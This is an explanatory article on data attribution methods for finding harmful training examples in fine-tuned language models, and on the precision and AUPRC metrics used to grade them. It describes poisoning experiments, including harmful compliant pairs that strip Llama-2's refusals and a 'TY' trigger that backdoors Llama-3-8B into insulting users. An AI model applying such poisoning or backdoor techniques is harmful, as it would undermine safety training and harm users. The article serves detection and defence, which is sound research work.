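# Evaluating data attribution for harmful training examples

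## What does it mean to trace harmful behaviour to training examples?

Training data attribution scores a model's training examples by how much each one contributed to a given output or behaviour. The mathematics comes from robust statistics, where statisticians used it to find the data points that change a fitted model the most. Researchers now apply it to large language models, partly to diagnose harmful behaviour. When a chat model gives dangerous instructions or states a falsehood, attribution should identify the examples it learned this from.

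In *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built a small instance of the problem. They took Llama-2-7B-chat, a Meta model of about seven billion parameters that refuses most dangerous requests, and fine-tuned it (continued its training on a smaller dataset) with 5,000 pairs of prompts and responses. Of these, 4,750 were ordinary instructions, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy. The other 250 paired a harmful request with a compliant answer. In one, the prompt is a request for a program to stalk and harass people, and the response begins "Sure, here's a program". The team then gave the model 1,000 further harmful requests and used a separate text classifier to judge the replies. The attack success rate, the share of harmful test prompts that get an unsafe answer, was 100%, compared with 0.53% for a copy of the model fine-tuned only on clean examples.

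Li and colleagues knew which 250 examples they had added, but a developer who had collected the same 5,000 pairs from several places would have to find them. One person could read 5,000 pairs in a few days. However, one stage of the training of OLMo 2 7B, the open model that *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examines, used 378,341 preference pairs. That is too many to read in practice, so an automatic ranking would be useful there.

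### From a query to a ranking

Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution in language models, give a definition that fits nearly all the work in this area. An attribution method is a function $\tau$ with three inputs: a training set $D = \{z_1, \dots, z_N\}$, a set $Q$ of reference examples, and the model's parameters $\theta$, the numbers that training adjusts. Its output is one score per training example:

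$$\tau(D, Q, \theta) \in \mathbb{R}^N$$

Ranking the training examples from highest to lowest score should put those responsible for the harmful behaviour at the top. Each example $z$ consists of a prompt and a response, as does each member of $Q$, called a query. In the Llama case, a query is a harmful request together with the unsafe answer whose origin the developer wants to find.

The function ranks all $N$ examples even if none of them caused the behaviour, so someone still has to decide how far down the list to look. Different methods also give scores in different units, so only their rankings can be compared. Most tests therefore grade the ranking, for instance by precision at k, the share of the k highest-ranked examples that the experimenters had planted.

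### Influence functions

The most direct way to measure an example's effect on a model is leave-one-out retraining, which means removing the example, training the model again and comparing the two models. Doing this for each of the 5,000 pairs above would take 5,000 fine-tuning runs. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought influence functions to deep learning. This classical technique estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining the model.

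The estimate rests on the loss $L(z, \theta)$, which for a language model is high when the model finds the recorded response improbable, and on the gradient $\nabla_\theta L$, a list with one number per parameter giving the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter grows. The influence score of a training example $z$ for a query $q$ is

$$\mathrm{IF}(z, q) = \nabla_\theta L(q, \theta)^\top \, H^{-1} \, \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$$

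where $H$, the Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The formula reads most easily from right to left. The gradient of $z$ gives the direction in which this example pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian corrects that pull for the resistance of the rest of the training set: it shrinks movements that would raise the loss on many other examples and enlarges those that would cost them little. The gradient of $q$ then converts the movement of the parameters into a change of loss on the query.

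Koh and Liang derive the score by giving $z$ a small extra weight $\epsilon$ in the training objective and computing how fast the best parameters change as $\epsilon$ grows. Deleting $z$ is the same as setting $\epsilon = -1/N$, so the predicted rise in the query's loss after deletion is $\mathrm{IF}(z,q)/N$. A positive score therefore means that the model is predicted to give the unsafe answer less readily without $z$. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) interprets the sign the same way, so that removing an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in the output and removing one with a negative score should raise it. Papers differ on where they put the minus sign, so it helps to check the convention before comparing two sets of scores.

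The inverse Hessian takes the most computation, and a small experiment by Koh and Liang shows what it adds. They trained a simple classifier to tell handwritten 1s from 7s and looked at one test image of a 7. Without the inverse Hessian, the calculation relied on plain similarity and rated every training image of a 7 as helpful and every 1 as harmful. With it, many of the training 7s turned out to be harmful, because they looked so unlike the test image that they made the classifier less sure of its answer.

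The formula has two problems when applied to a language model. First, the Hessian for a model with seven billion parameters has about $4.9 \times 10^{19}$ entries, too many for any computer to store, let alone invert. Second, the derivation assumes that training has reached the single lowest point of a bowl-shaped loss, but developers stop training large networks early, on a loss surface with many low points. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) addresses the second problem by replacing $H$ with $G + \lambda I$, where $G$ is the Gauss-Newton Hessian, an approximation that never has negative curvature, and $\lambda$ is a small positive number called damping. The new matrix always has an inverse, but the score now estimates something different, namely what would happen if one started from the finished model and changed the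 weight of $z$, with a penalty for moving far from the model's present outputs and parameters. Grosse and colleagues warn that influence functions in neural networks match real retraining poorly.

Their answer to the problem of size is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It treats the layers of the network as independent, so that $G$ falls into one block per layer, and builds each block from two much smaller matrices: $A$, which records how the layer's inputs vary together, and $S$, which does the same for the gradients at its outputs. With $Q_A$ and $Q_S$ as the eigenvectors of the two and $\Lambda$ as a diagonal matrix of eigenvalues that the method fits afresh, the inverse for one layer becomes

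$$(G + \lambda I)^{-1} v \approx U (\Lambda + \lambda I)^{-1} U^\top v, \qquad U = Q_A \otimes Q_S$$

where $v$ is the gradient to be corrected and $\otimes$ is the Kronecker product. For a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, the full block would have some 16.8 million rows; $A$ and $S$ have about 4,100 each. Grosse and colleagues used this to compute influence scores for models of up to 52 billion parameters.

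DataInf takes a different shortcut. The curvature matrix is an average over training examples, and DataInf swaps the order of averaging and inverting. If $C_i$ is the contribution of example $i$, then

$$\Big(\tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i C_i + \lambda I\Big)^{-1} \approx \tfrac{1}{N}\sum_i (C_i + \lambda I)^{-1}$$

The two sides are not equal. For example, with a single parameter, no damping and two examples whose curvatures are 1 and 3, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is about 0.67.

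### Gradient products and cosines

Leaving the Hessian out altogether saves most of the work. TracIn, the standard method of this type, has a simple justification, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, restate. Suppose that one step of training uses only the example $z$, with plain gradient descent and step size $\eta$. The parameters move by $-\eta \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$, and to a first approximation the loss on the query changes by $-\eta$ times the dot product of the two gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the step on $z$ also made the query's response more likely. TracIn adds this up over checkpoints $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$, copies of the model saved during training:

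$$\mathrm{TracIn}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \eta_i \, \nabla_\theta L(q, \theta_i) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta_i)$$

The sum describes the training run that took place. Unlike an influence function, it does not estimate what model a run without $z$ would have produced, and the other examples might well have made up for the absence of $z$. Grad Dot computes the same score from the final model alone, as $\nabla_\theta L(q, \theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)$.

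A dot product grows with the length of the vectors as well as with their agreement, and for language models this does real damage. The gradient of a response is an average over its tokens (the words and word pieces that the model processes), and Xia and colleagues found that short responses have larger gradients than long ones, so that short examples crowd the top of the ranking whatever they are about. Grad Sim removes the effect by dividing by both lengths, which leaves the cosine of the angle between the gradients:

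$$\mathrm{GradSim}(z, q) = \frac{\nabla_\theta L(q, \theta) \cdot \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta)}{\lVert \nabla_\theta L(q, \theta) \rVert \, \lVert \nabla_\theta L(z, \theta) \rVert}$$

Suppose the query's gradient has length 1. A three-word training response has a gradient of length 10 and a cosine of 0.5 with the query's gradient, while a long harmful response has a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.95. Grad Dot scores them 5 and 1.9, so it ranks the short response first, whereas Grad Sim ranks the harmful one first because it uses only the cosine. Li and colleagues test a related fix called TracIn (LN), which normalises each gradient vector before taking the dot product.

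LESS goes two steps further. Developers rarely train language models with plain gradient descent; they use Adam, an optimiser that keeps running averages of past gradients and scales the step for each parameter accordingly. LESS therefore replaces the raw gradient of the training example with $\Gamma(z, \theta_i)$, the update that Adam would make on it, and sums cosines over checkpoints:

$$\mathrm{LESS}(z, q) = \sum_{i=1}^{T} \eta_i \cos\big(\nabla_\theta L(q, \theta_i), \, \Gamma(z, \theta_i)\big)$$

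Before taking the cosines, LESS multiplies each vector by a random matrix of plus and minus ones, which compresses it to 8,192 numbers while roughly preserving dot products. When there are several queries, LESS averages their gradients within each subtask and gives the training example its highest score across the subtasks. Xia and colleagues designed LESS to choose useful training data for a skill such as answering questions, so they keep the top-ranked examples, whereas a search for harmful data would remove them. Jiao and colleagues run LESS with one checkpoint instead of several to make the comparison with Grad Sim fair, so their results are for a version that takes less compute than the original.

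The comparisons include two more gradient-based methods, RapidIn and LoGra. RapidIn uses the same first-order approximation as TracIn but first compresses each gradient by random shuffling and projection, to 65,536 numbers in Li and colleagues' runs. LoGra approximates influence functions within a reduced set of parameters and needs its own training software to record the gradients.

### Comparing activations instead

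As a language model reads a text, each of its layers computes a vector for every token, called a hidden state or activation. Texts on similar subjects tend to have similar activations. Representation similarity, or Rep-Sim, uses only this. It takes the last layer's activation at the last token, here written $a(\cdot)$, for both examples:

$$\mathrm{RepSim}(z, q) = \cos\big(a(z), a(q)\big)$$

Jiao and colleagues list Rep-Sim among the baselines that are not attribution methods, because its formula does not estimate how training on $z$ changed the model. The formula would score a text that was never in the training set in the same way.

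RepT, the method that Li and colleagues propose, joins an activation to a gradient. Its signature for an example consists of the activation at the last token of the prompt, $a_{\text{last}}$, followed by the gradient of the loss with respect to the activation at the first token of the response, $g_{\text{first}}$. The score is the cosine between two signatures:

$$h(z) = [\,a_{\text{last}}(z)\,;\, g_{\text{first}}(z)\,], \qquad \mathrm{RepT}(z, q) = \cos\big(h(z), h(q)\big)$$

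The first half summarises the request, and the second gives the direction in which the model's internal state would have to move for the model to begin the recorded answer. Both halves come from the same layer. The method compares each layer's activations with those of the layer before and picks the layer where the similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no single lowest point.

RepT is closely related to the gradient methods, although it is described in different terms. For one token passing through one ordinary layer, the gradient of the weights is the product of the layer's input and the gradient at its output, so the dot product of two such gradients equals the similarity of the inputs multiplied by the similarity of the output gradients. RepT adds two similarities of much the same kind instead of multiplying them as Grad Dot does. Adding lets strong agreement in one half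 make up for disagreement in the other, whereas multiplying requires both to agree. It also gives more weight to the half with larger values. Li and colleagues report that the two halves together find harmful examples better than either alone. But a refusal of a harmful request has nearly the same first half as a compliant answer to it, so only the second half can distinguish them.

### LoRA and full fine-tuning

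The number of entries in a parameter gradient depends on how the developer fine-tuned the model. Full fine-tuning updates every weight. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a pair of thin matrices beside some of them, so that a frozen matrix $W$ acts as $W + BA$, up to a constant factor on $BA$, where $B$ has $r$ columns and $A$ has $r$ rows. Li and colleagues used $r = 4$ on two matrices in each layer. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, and these matrices are 4,096 by 4,096, so LoRA trains $2 \times 32 \times 4 \times 8{,}192$, or about 2.1 million, numbers instead of about seven billion. The parameter gradient shrinks by the same ratio. The activations that Rep-Sim and RepT compare are the same size under either kind of training.

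### Filters that do no attribution

Someone who only wants to remove harmful text from a dataset may not need the trained model. A moderation classifier is a separate model trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Jiao and colleagues test several, including Llama Guard, WildGuard and OpenAI's moderation service. A classifier doesn't use the query or the parameters $\theta$, so its ranking is the same whichever model produced the harmful output and whatever that output was, and it can run before training begins. BM25, a formula from search engines, uses the query but not the model. It ranks training examples by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words.

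These are serious alternatives, and an attribution method that cannot beat them is hard to justify given the computation it needs. But a classifier finds only the kinds of fault its makers had in mind. In another of Li and colleagues' tests, 100 of 1,000 training examples give the chemical symbol for sodium where the correct answer is silver. A moderation classifier would find nothing unsafe in a sentence that wrongly calls a Roman coin nearly pure "Na". An attribution method can at least compare training examples with a query in which the model repeats the error.

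### Planted examples and causal examples

Grading any of these rankings requires a definition of a correct hit, and researchers use two. Under the first, an example is a correct hit if the experimenters planted it. Li and colleagues use planted examples as ground truth and call them "known causal samples". Under the second, an example is a correct hit if the model would behave differently without it, which only retraining can establish.

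The Llama case shows how much these can differ. Attack success rose from 0.53% with clean data to 100% with the 250 harmful pairs mixed in, which is good evidence that the 250 together caused the change but weak evidence about any one of them. Suppose 100 such pairs are enough to break the model's refusals. Then deleting any single pair would change nothing, and neither would deleting the top 50 from a ranking that puts all 250 planted pairs first, because 200 would remain. That ranking would be perfect by the planting standard, even though its top 50 had no effect by the retraining standard. The reverse can also happen. An innocuous example that teaches the model to open every reply with "Sure, here's" might weaken its refusals, and a method that correctly ranked it highly would score worse by the planting standard because nobody planted it.

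The retraining standard is hard to apply to single examples because the effect of one example is usually tiny. Deng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *dattri*, a software library for attribution, compared nine methods on small models. In neural networks, all nine did about as well as chance at predicting the result of leave-one-out retraining. Six of them beat chance on the linear datamodeling score, which tests larger groups of examples. For this test, the team trained 50 models on random halves of the data and checked whether the summed attribution scores of each half predicted how its model behaved. The effects of single examples may be too small to distinguish from ordinary variation between training runs. For harmful data, groups are the more useful unit anyway, because a developer who cleans a dataset deletes many examples at once.

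Newer work has begun to treat the two senses separately. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled splits of the data and found that high-scoring examples are relevant on average but do not always have the property in question. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) start from a training set in which the harmful examples are already known and ask which of them matter most. That question would not arise if planted and causal meant the same thing. Which sense to use depends on the goal. A company that must not train on instructions for stalking needs to remove every such text, whether or not it changed the model. If the aim is to stop the model from giving the instructions, the company needs to remove only the examples that cause it to do so, and some of those may look harmless.

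## What do precision at k and the area under the precision-recall curve measure?

Grading a ranking by the planting standard is a matter of counting. Let $m$ be the number of planted examples in a training set of $N$ examples, and let $h_k$ be the number of them among the $k$ highest-ranked, which this section calls hits. Precision at k and recall at k divide the hits by different totals:

$$\mathrm{P@}k = \frac{h_k}{k}, \qquad \mathrm{R@}k = \frac{h_k}{m}$$

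Precision matters most to someone who has to read or delete the top of the list, because $1 - \mathrm{P@}k$ is the share of that work that goes on harmless examples. Recall matters to someone who worries about what remains in the dataset afterwards. F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, which simplifies to

$$\mathrm{F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{P@}k \cdot \mathrm{R@}k}{\mathrm{P@}k + \mathrm{R@}k} = \frac{2h_k}{k + m}$$

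When $k = m$, all three scores are equal.

In one test, Li and colleagues planted 250 harmful examples among 5,000. A random ranking would average a P@k of 250/5,000, or 0.05, at every $k$. LESS, applied to Llama-2-7B, had a P@10 of 0.904, P@50 of 0.610, P@100 of 0.425 and P@250 of 0.240. Multiplying each value by its $k$ gives the number of hits in the top $k$, and the difference between successive counts gives the number of hits between those ranks. The counts can be fractional because the published values are averages over many queries.

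| Ranks | Hits in this stretch | Share planted | P@k at the last rank | R@k at the last rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 9.0 | 90% | 0.904 | 0.036 |
| 11–50 | 21.5 | 54% | 0.610 | 0.122 |
| 51–100 | 12.0 | 24% | 0.425 | 0.170 |
| 101–250 | 17.5 | 12% | 0.240 | 0.240 |
| 251–5,000 | 190.0 | 4% | 0.050 | 1.000 |

P@k is cumulative, so accurate top ranks can keep it high even when lower ranks are much less accurate. At the very top of the LESS ranking, nine in ten examples are planted, but between ranks 101 and 250 only about 12% are. That is a little over twice the chance level, while P@250 is nearly five times chance. A developer who deleted the top 250 would remove 60 harmful examples and 190 harmless ones, and leave 190 harmful ones in the data.

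Comparing P@k with the chance level also shows when a ranking is no better than random, or worse. In the same test, DataInf had a P@50 of 0.000 and a P@250 of 0.028, so a random ranking would have found more of the planted examples. In another test, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to insult the user whenever a prompt began with "TY". The base rate was again 0.05, and P@k for LESS stayed between 0.048 and 0.056, about what a random ranking would produce.

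### Scores for the whole ranking

A single cutoff ignores everything below it and the order of everything above it. The area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) uses the whole ranking. As $k$ grows from 1 to $N$, recall climbs from near 0 to 1 while precision usually falls, and plotting precision against recall gives the curve. The usual way to compute the area is average precision:

$$\mathrm{AUPRC} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{i}{r_i}$$

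Here $r_i$ is the rank of the $i$-th planted example from the top, so each term is the precision at the point where that example appears. If a dataset has two planted examples, ranked 1 and 10, the terms are 1/1 and 2/10, and the AUPRC is 0.6. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random one scores about the base rate.

Some software uses a different formula. Joining the two points of the small example with a straight line instead of a step gives an area of 0.8. The repository *wychencuhk/AUPRC_project* (2024) contains the code for a study of this problem. The study's title describes the AUPRC values from common tools as "conflicting and overly-optimistic". A paper that reports AUPRC should therefore name its formula or its software.

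*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution* (Pan, Shi and colleagues, 2025) compares moderation classifiers with DABUF, the paper's own attribution method, which ranks training examples by the cosine between gradients, much as LESS does. One test set contains unsafe examples from XSTest-Response, a collection of prompts and responses with safety labels. On this set, the classifier Llama Guard and DABUF on Llama-3-8B each placed 57 unsafe examples in the top 100, so their precision, recall and F1 were identical. However, Llama Guard's AUPRC was 0.825 and DABUF's was 0.741. Llama Guard must have ranked its 57 unsafe examples higher within the top 100, or ranked the remaining ones closer to the top 100, or both.

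Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) looks only at the first hit for each query. With $M$ queries, and $r_1(q)$ as the rank of the first correct example for query $q$,

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{q} \frac{1}{r_1(q)}$$

Reciprocal rank depends only on the first hit, so the ranking with hits at 1 and 10 has a reciprocal rank of 1, and moving the second hit to rank 5,000 would not change it. Jiao and colleagues report MRR and R@50 for a task that traces false facts to the training examples containing them. On Llama-3.1-8B, LESS had a higher MRR than Grad Sim (0.991 versus 0.970), but Grad Sim found 62.6% of the relevant examples in its top 50 and LESS only 49.1%. MRR suits someone who wants one piece of evidence for where a claim came from, but it is nearly irrelevant for cleaning a dataset.

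### Ceilings and list lengths

No method can find more planted examples than there are, and this limits the scores:

$$\mathrm{P@}k \le \min\left(1, \frac{m}{k}\right), \qquad \mathrm{R@}k \le \min\left(1, \frac{k}{m}\right)$$

The XSTest-Response set has 66 planted examples, so P@100 cannot exceed 0.66. The moderation classifier WildGuard scored 59%, which means it found 59 of the 66, or 89%. (Pan and colleagues give the number planted as 65, but their recall figures fit only 66, and Jiao and colleagues also count 66.) ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots, has 97 planted examples, so its ceiling is 0.97. DABUF on Llama-3-8B had similar precision on the two sets, 51% on ToxicChat and 57% on XSTest-Response, but its recall was 53% on ToxicChat and 86% on XSTest-Response.

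Recall cannot reach 1 when the list is shorter than the number of planted examples. In a third test, Pan and colleagues planted 150 biographies of female physicians with the wrong label "nurse" and again looked at the top 100. Recall could not exceed 0.667, so the 0.447 that DABUF reached with the Gemma-2-9B model is about two thirds of the maximum. Setting $k = m$ allows both precision and recall to reach 1. This is easy in an experiment, but a developer with an unexamined dataset doesn't know $m$.

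Precision values are comparable only if the lists have the same length. Pan and colleagues state that they computed precision, recall and F1 on the top 100 examples, so every precision should be a whole percentage. But GradSafe, a filter that inspects gradients on a few safety-related parameters, has a precision of 51.1% on ToxicChat, with a recall of 47.4%. That recall means it found 46 of the 97 planted examples, and 46 hits at 51.1% precision means a list of 90. The F1 of 49.2% agrees, because $2 \times 46 / (90 + 97)$ is 0.492. WildGuard also had 46 hits, but in a list of 100, so its precision is 46.0% and its F1 is 46.7%. GradSafe's apparent lead on both scores therefore comes entirely from its list being ten entries shorter. If its list really had 90 entries, ten more would have left it level with WildGuard at worst, and ahead if any of them were planted.

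A similar check turns up a conflict in the biography test. Ada3, a text-embedding model from OpenAI that Pan and colleagues used as a baseline, had 50 hits in its top 100 and an AUPRC of 0.089. The lowest AUPRC compatible with 50 hits comes from placing them as late as possible, at ranks 51 to 100, with the other 100 planted examples at the very bottom of the 10,150. This gives

$$\frac{1}{150}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{50}\frac{i}{50+i} + \sum_{i=51}^{150}\frac{i}{10{,}000+i}\right) \approx \frac{15.6 + 1.0}{150} \approx 0.11$$

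Either one of the two figures is wrong or they come from different rankings. DABUF's AUPRCs of 0.474 and 0.530 are far above either value, so DABUF still scores higher.

### The base rate

Suppose a detector catches 90% of harmful examples and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. If $\pi$ is the base rate, its precision is

$$\frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.01\,(1 - \pi)}$$

Among 5,000 examples with a base rate of 5%, the detector flags 225 harmful and about 48 harmless examples, so its precision is about 83%. If 0.1% of the pairs were harmful in a dataset the size of the OLMo 2 preference data (378,341 pairs), the same detector would flag 340 of the 378 harmful pairs and about 3,780 harmless ones, so its precision would be about 8%. The detector's error rates are the same in both cases, but precision is lower in the second because there is more clean data for each harmful example.

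This affects comparisons between the published tests. Pan and colleagues and Jiao and colleagues both planted 97 unsafe examples from ToxicChat, but Pan's team planted them among about 41,700 other examples and Jiao's team among about 10,000. The imaginary detector would have a precision of about 17% in the larger set and 47% in the smaller. Pan and colleagues say that planted data made up less than 0.025% of the total in all their jailbreak experiments, but 97 in 41,797 is 0.23%, nearly ten times as much. They may have meant 0.25%, which would be correct. At 0.025%, there would be only about ten harmful examples, so precision on the top 100 could not exceed about 10%.

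AUPRC is an average of precisions, so it depends on the base rate in the same way. Dividing a score by the base rate to get the improvement over chance helps only a little. The largest possible improvement is 20-fold at a base rate of 5% and about 430-fold at 0.23%, so tests with rarer harm can get higher ratios. Reporting the number of planted examples and the dataset size beside every score is more useful, because readers can then work out the chance level and the ceiling.

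### Averaging over queries

An attribution method scores each pair of training example and query, which gives a table with $N$ rows and $M$ columns. The tests reduce this table to a single number in different ways.

Li and colleagues rank the training examples separately for each query. They do not spell out the averaging, but their P@10 values show that it took place. One ranking can only have a P@10 of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, so 0.904 has to be a mean over many rankings. In their toxicity task, Jiao and colleagues instead average the scores in each row and rank once:

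$$\bar{s}(z) = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{j=1}^{M} \tau(z, q_j)$$

They then compute the AUPRC of the ranking by $\bar{s}$. DABUF combines the queries even earlier. It sums their gradients and takes the cosine between that sum and each training example's gradient, so queries with larger gradients have more influence.

Averaging the scores across queries before computing P@k can give a substantially different result from computing P@k for each query and averaging afterward. For example, a training set might contain two harmful answers about weapons, two harmful answers about fraud and four clean examples. For a query about weapons, the weapons examples score 0.9, the clean ones 0.3 and the fraud examples 0.1. For a query about fraud, the weapons and fraud scores are swapped. The top four for each query contain two harmful examples and two clean ones, so the mean P@4 is 0.5. If the scores are averaged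 first, all four harmful examples score 0.5 and the clean ones 0.3, so P@4 is 1.

Averaging scores across queries before ranking can also lower precision when the scores have no fixed scale, as with dot products. Suppose one query ranks the data perfectly, with scores of 1 for every harmful example and 0 for every clean one, while another ranks it backwards on a larger scale, with 0 for harmful examples and 10 for clean ones. Ranking separately for each query gives P@4 values of 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.5. The averaged scores are 0.5 for harmful examples and 5 for clean ones, so P@4 is 0. Cosines limit this problem because they always lie between −1 and 1.

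Separate rankings fit the question of where one particular answer came from, but the grading counts every planted example as correct for every query, which is a strange standard for that question. If only 30 of the 250 harmful examples relate to stalking, a method that ranks those 30 first for a query about stalking has arguably answered well, but its P@250 could be as low as 0.12. The steep fall of LESS from 0.904 to 0.240 is consistent with such selective behaviour, but also with a method that runs out of signal. An averaged ranking fits the question of which examples in the dataset are harmful, and for that question it is right to expect all 250.

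The mean over separate rankings also doesn't show how they differ. A mean P@10 of 0.904 could come from 1,000 queries with about nine hits each, or from 904 queries with ten hits and 96 with none. In the second case, a developer investigating one bad answer has roughly a one in ten chance of getting a list with no hits. A histogram of the P@10 values for each query would distinguish the two cases.

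### The truncated auPRC in the RepT paper

Li and colleagues also report a score they call auPRC, which they describe as "top-k truncated" without giving a formula or the value of $k$. RepT's auPRC on Llama-2-7B is 1.000. An ordinary AUPRC of exactly 1 requires every planted example to rank above every clean one for every query, which would make P@10 equal to 1 as well. However, RepT's P@10 is 0.996, and its P@250 is 0.988.

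Rounding does not explain the difference. The reported P@10, P@50 and P@100 are all 0.996. With these values, the mean AUPRC is highest if 996 of every 1,000 rankings are perfect and the other four have all 250 planted examples at ranks 101 to 350. Each of those four would have an AUPRC of about 0.5, so the mean would be about 0.998. Spreading the same misses over more rankings would lower it slightly further.

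The discrepancy is only 0.002 for RepT but much larger for LESS. LESS has a P@250 of 0.240, which means 60 hits in the top 250. The ordinary AUPRC is highest, at 0.571, if these hits fill ranks 1 to 60 and the other 190 planted examples fill ranks 251 to 440. Li and colleagues report 0.591, which is impossible under the ordinary definition. A realistic value is far below the maximum. If the 190 examples are scattered evenly below rank 250, the ordinary AUPRC is only about 0.2.

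One formula that comes close to the published figure averages precision over the hits inside the top $K$ and ignores the planted examples outside it:

$$\mathrm{auPRC}_K = \frac{1}{h_K} \sum_{i=1}^{h_K} \frac{i}{r_i}, \qquad K = 250$$

The published P@k values allow a rough estimate of this quantity. Spreading the hits evenly within each stretch of the ranking gives about 0.57 for LESS on Llama-2-7B, 0.71 on Qwen2.5-7B and 0.63 on Llama-3-8B, compared with reported values of 0.591, 0.728 and 0.642. The estimates should be slightly low, since hits will tend to be concentrated near the top of each stretch. However, the formula fails for LoGra on Llama-3-8B, where it gives about 0.09 and the reported value is 0.046. It also gives about 0.998 for RepT rather than the reported 1.000, though dropping queries that have no hits in the top 250 could explain the difference. The formula is therefore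 only a plausible guess. Li and colleagues published the paper at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in April 2026, and their released code should show whether they used this formula.

If the guess is right, the truncated score lacks AUPRC's main advantage, because it does not penalise a ranking for missing planted examples. A ranking with one planted example at rank 1 and the other 249 below rank 250 would get a truncated score of 1, the maximum, although its ordinary AUPRC could be at most about 0.31.

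It is risky to compare AUPRC figures across the two benchmarks. Jiao and colleagues report an AUPRC of 0.627 for LESS on Llama-3.1-8B when the clean data contains no refusals of harmful requests, which is close to the 0.591 for LESS in the RepT paper. However, the 0.627 covers the whole ranking, comes from averaged scores, and belongs to test sets where less than 1% of the data is planted. The RepT paper's base rate is 5%, and its result would probably be near 0.2 if measured as an ordinary AUPRC.

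### How certain are the scores?

All of these scores come from a limited number of planted examples and queries, and usually from one trained model. Li and colleagues report no uncertainty intervals for their scores, and Pan and colleagues report none for their main detection scores.

The small number of planted examples by itself leaves considerable uncertainty about recall. WildGuard found 59 of the 66 on XSTest-Response, a recall of 89%. If the 66 are a random draw from all unsafe examples of that kind, a standard 95% interval for its recall runs from about 80% to 95%. DABUF and Llama Guard each found 57, and their recall of 86% is well inside that interval. All three methods ranked the same 66 examples, so a sharper comparison would list the examples that one method found and another missed. Even then, a difference of two hits would still be very weak evidence that WildGuard is better.

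The bootstrap gives a confidence interval for the uncertainty due to the choice of queries, without any further training. Suppose a researcher has a P@10 value for each of 1,000 queries. They draw 1,000 queries at random with replacement and take the mean of their P@10 values. After they repeat this several thousand times, the middle 95% of the means gives the confidence interval. To compare two methods, they use the same drawn queries for both and build the interval from the differences between the two means.

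A reader can bound the width of such an interval without the individual values. A quantity between 0 and 1 with mean $p$ has a standard deviation of at most $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, which is 0.29 for LESS's P@10 of 0.904. If all 1,000 of Li and colleagues' test prompts served as queries, the standard error of the mean is at most 0.0093, and the interval is no wider than about 0.886 to 0.922. With ten queries, the margin could be ten times as large. This calculation treats the queries as independent, but the harmful prompts in this test include mutations of one another. Several versions of one request provide less information than the same number of unrelated requests, so the bootstrap should resample whole families of related prompts.

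Where a benchmark averages scores before ranking, each repetition has to draw a new set of columns, average them, rerank the data and recompute the AUPRC. This takes little compute, but it works poorly with few queries. Jiao and colleagues use 30 reference examples for ToxicChat and only 10 for XSTest-Response. A draw of 10 from 10 with replacement contains about 6.5 different queries on average, so each repetition uses a less varied set than the real test did. Pan and colleagues found that detection on ToxicChat improved as they enlarged the set of target examples, which suggests that these repetitions would tend to underestimate the AUPRC. They drew ten target sets of each size and reported the mean and standard deviation, which shows how much the choice of targets matters.

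No amount of resampling queries covers the training run. The random seed sets the order of the training examples and the starting values of the LoRA matrices, and another seed would produce a somewhat different model, with different gradients and activations. Every query in the table uses the same model, so any peculiarity of that model shifts all the columns together and survives the averaging. With $R$ separately trained models and $M$ independent queries, the variance of the mean score is roughly

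$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{R} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{query}}^2}{M}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{query}}$ are the standard deviations between runs and between queries. Take $\sigma_{\text{query}} = 0.29$ with 1,000 queries, and suppose that scores vary between runs by 0.05. The queries contribute an error of about 0.009 and the single run contributes 0.05. Doubling the number of queries would hardly change the total, whereas training three models would bring it down from 0.051 to about 0.030.

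The figure of 0.05 is invented, because these papers do not report how much their P@k or AUPRC scores vary between runs. Jiao and colleagues do report this variation for another task, in which attribution is used to choose pre-training data. A new training seed changed a method's average accuracy on that task by up to 0.1 percentage points. BM25 and Grad Sim both scored 50.26% and Rep-Sim 50.23%, so a new seed could easily have reordered them. This figure does not carry over to the toxicity task, because accuracy on general benchmarks is a different quantity from the AUPRC of a toxicity ranking. For the toxicity task, Jiao and colleagues supply finished models so that everyone can test methods on the same ones. This saves a lot of computation and makes comparisons fairer, but every method's score is then affected by random variation in the same training runs. Measuring that effect would require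 fine-tuning each model several times with different seeds and recomputing all the rankings.

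## How are test sets with planted harmful examples built?

Most tests with planted examples follow the same steps:

1. Choose clean training examples, usually ordinary instructions with helpful answers.
2. Add a small number of examples with a known fault, and record which ones they are.
3. Fine-tune a model on the mixture.
4. Fine-tune a second copy on the clean examples alone, and compare the two models to confirm that the planted examples changed the behaviour.
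5. Choose queries that show the unwanted behaviour.
6. Rank all the training examples with the attribution method.
7. Score the ranking by how near the top the planted examples are.

The choice of clean data, planted data and queries largely decides how hard the test is.

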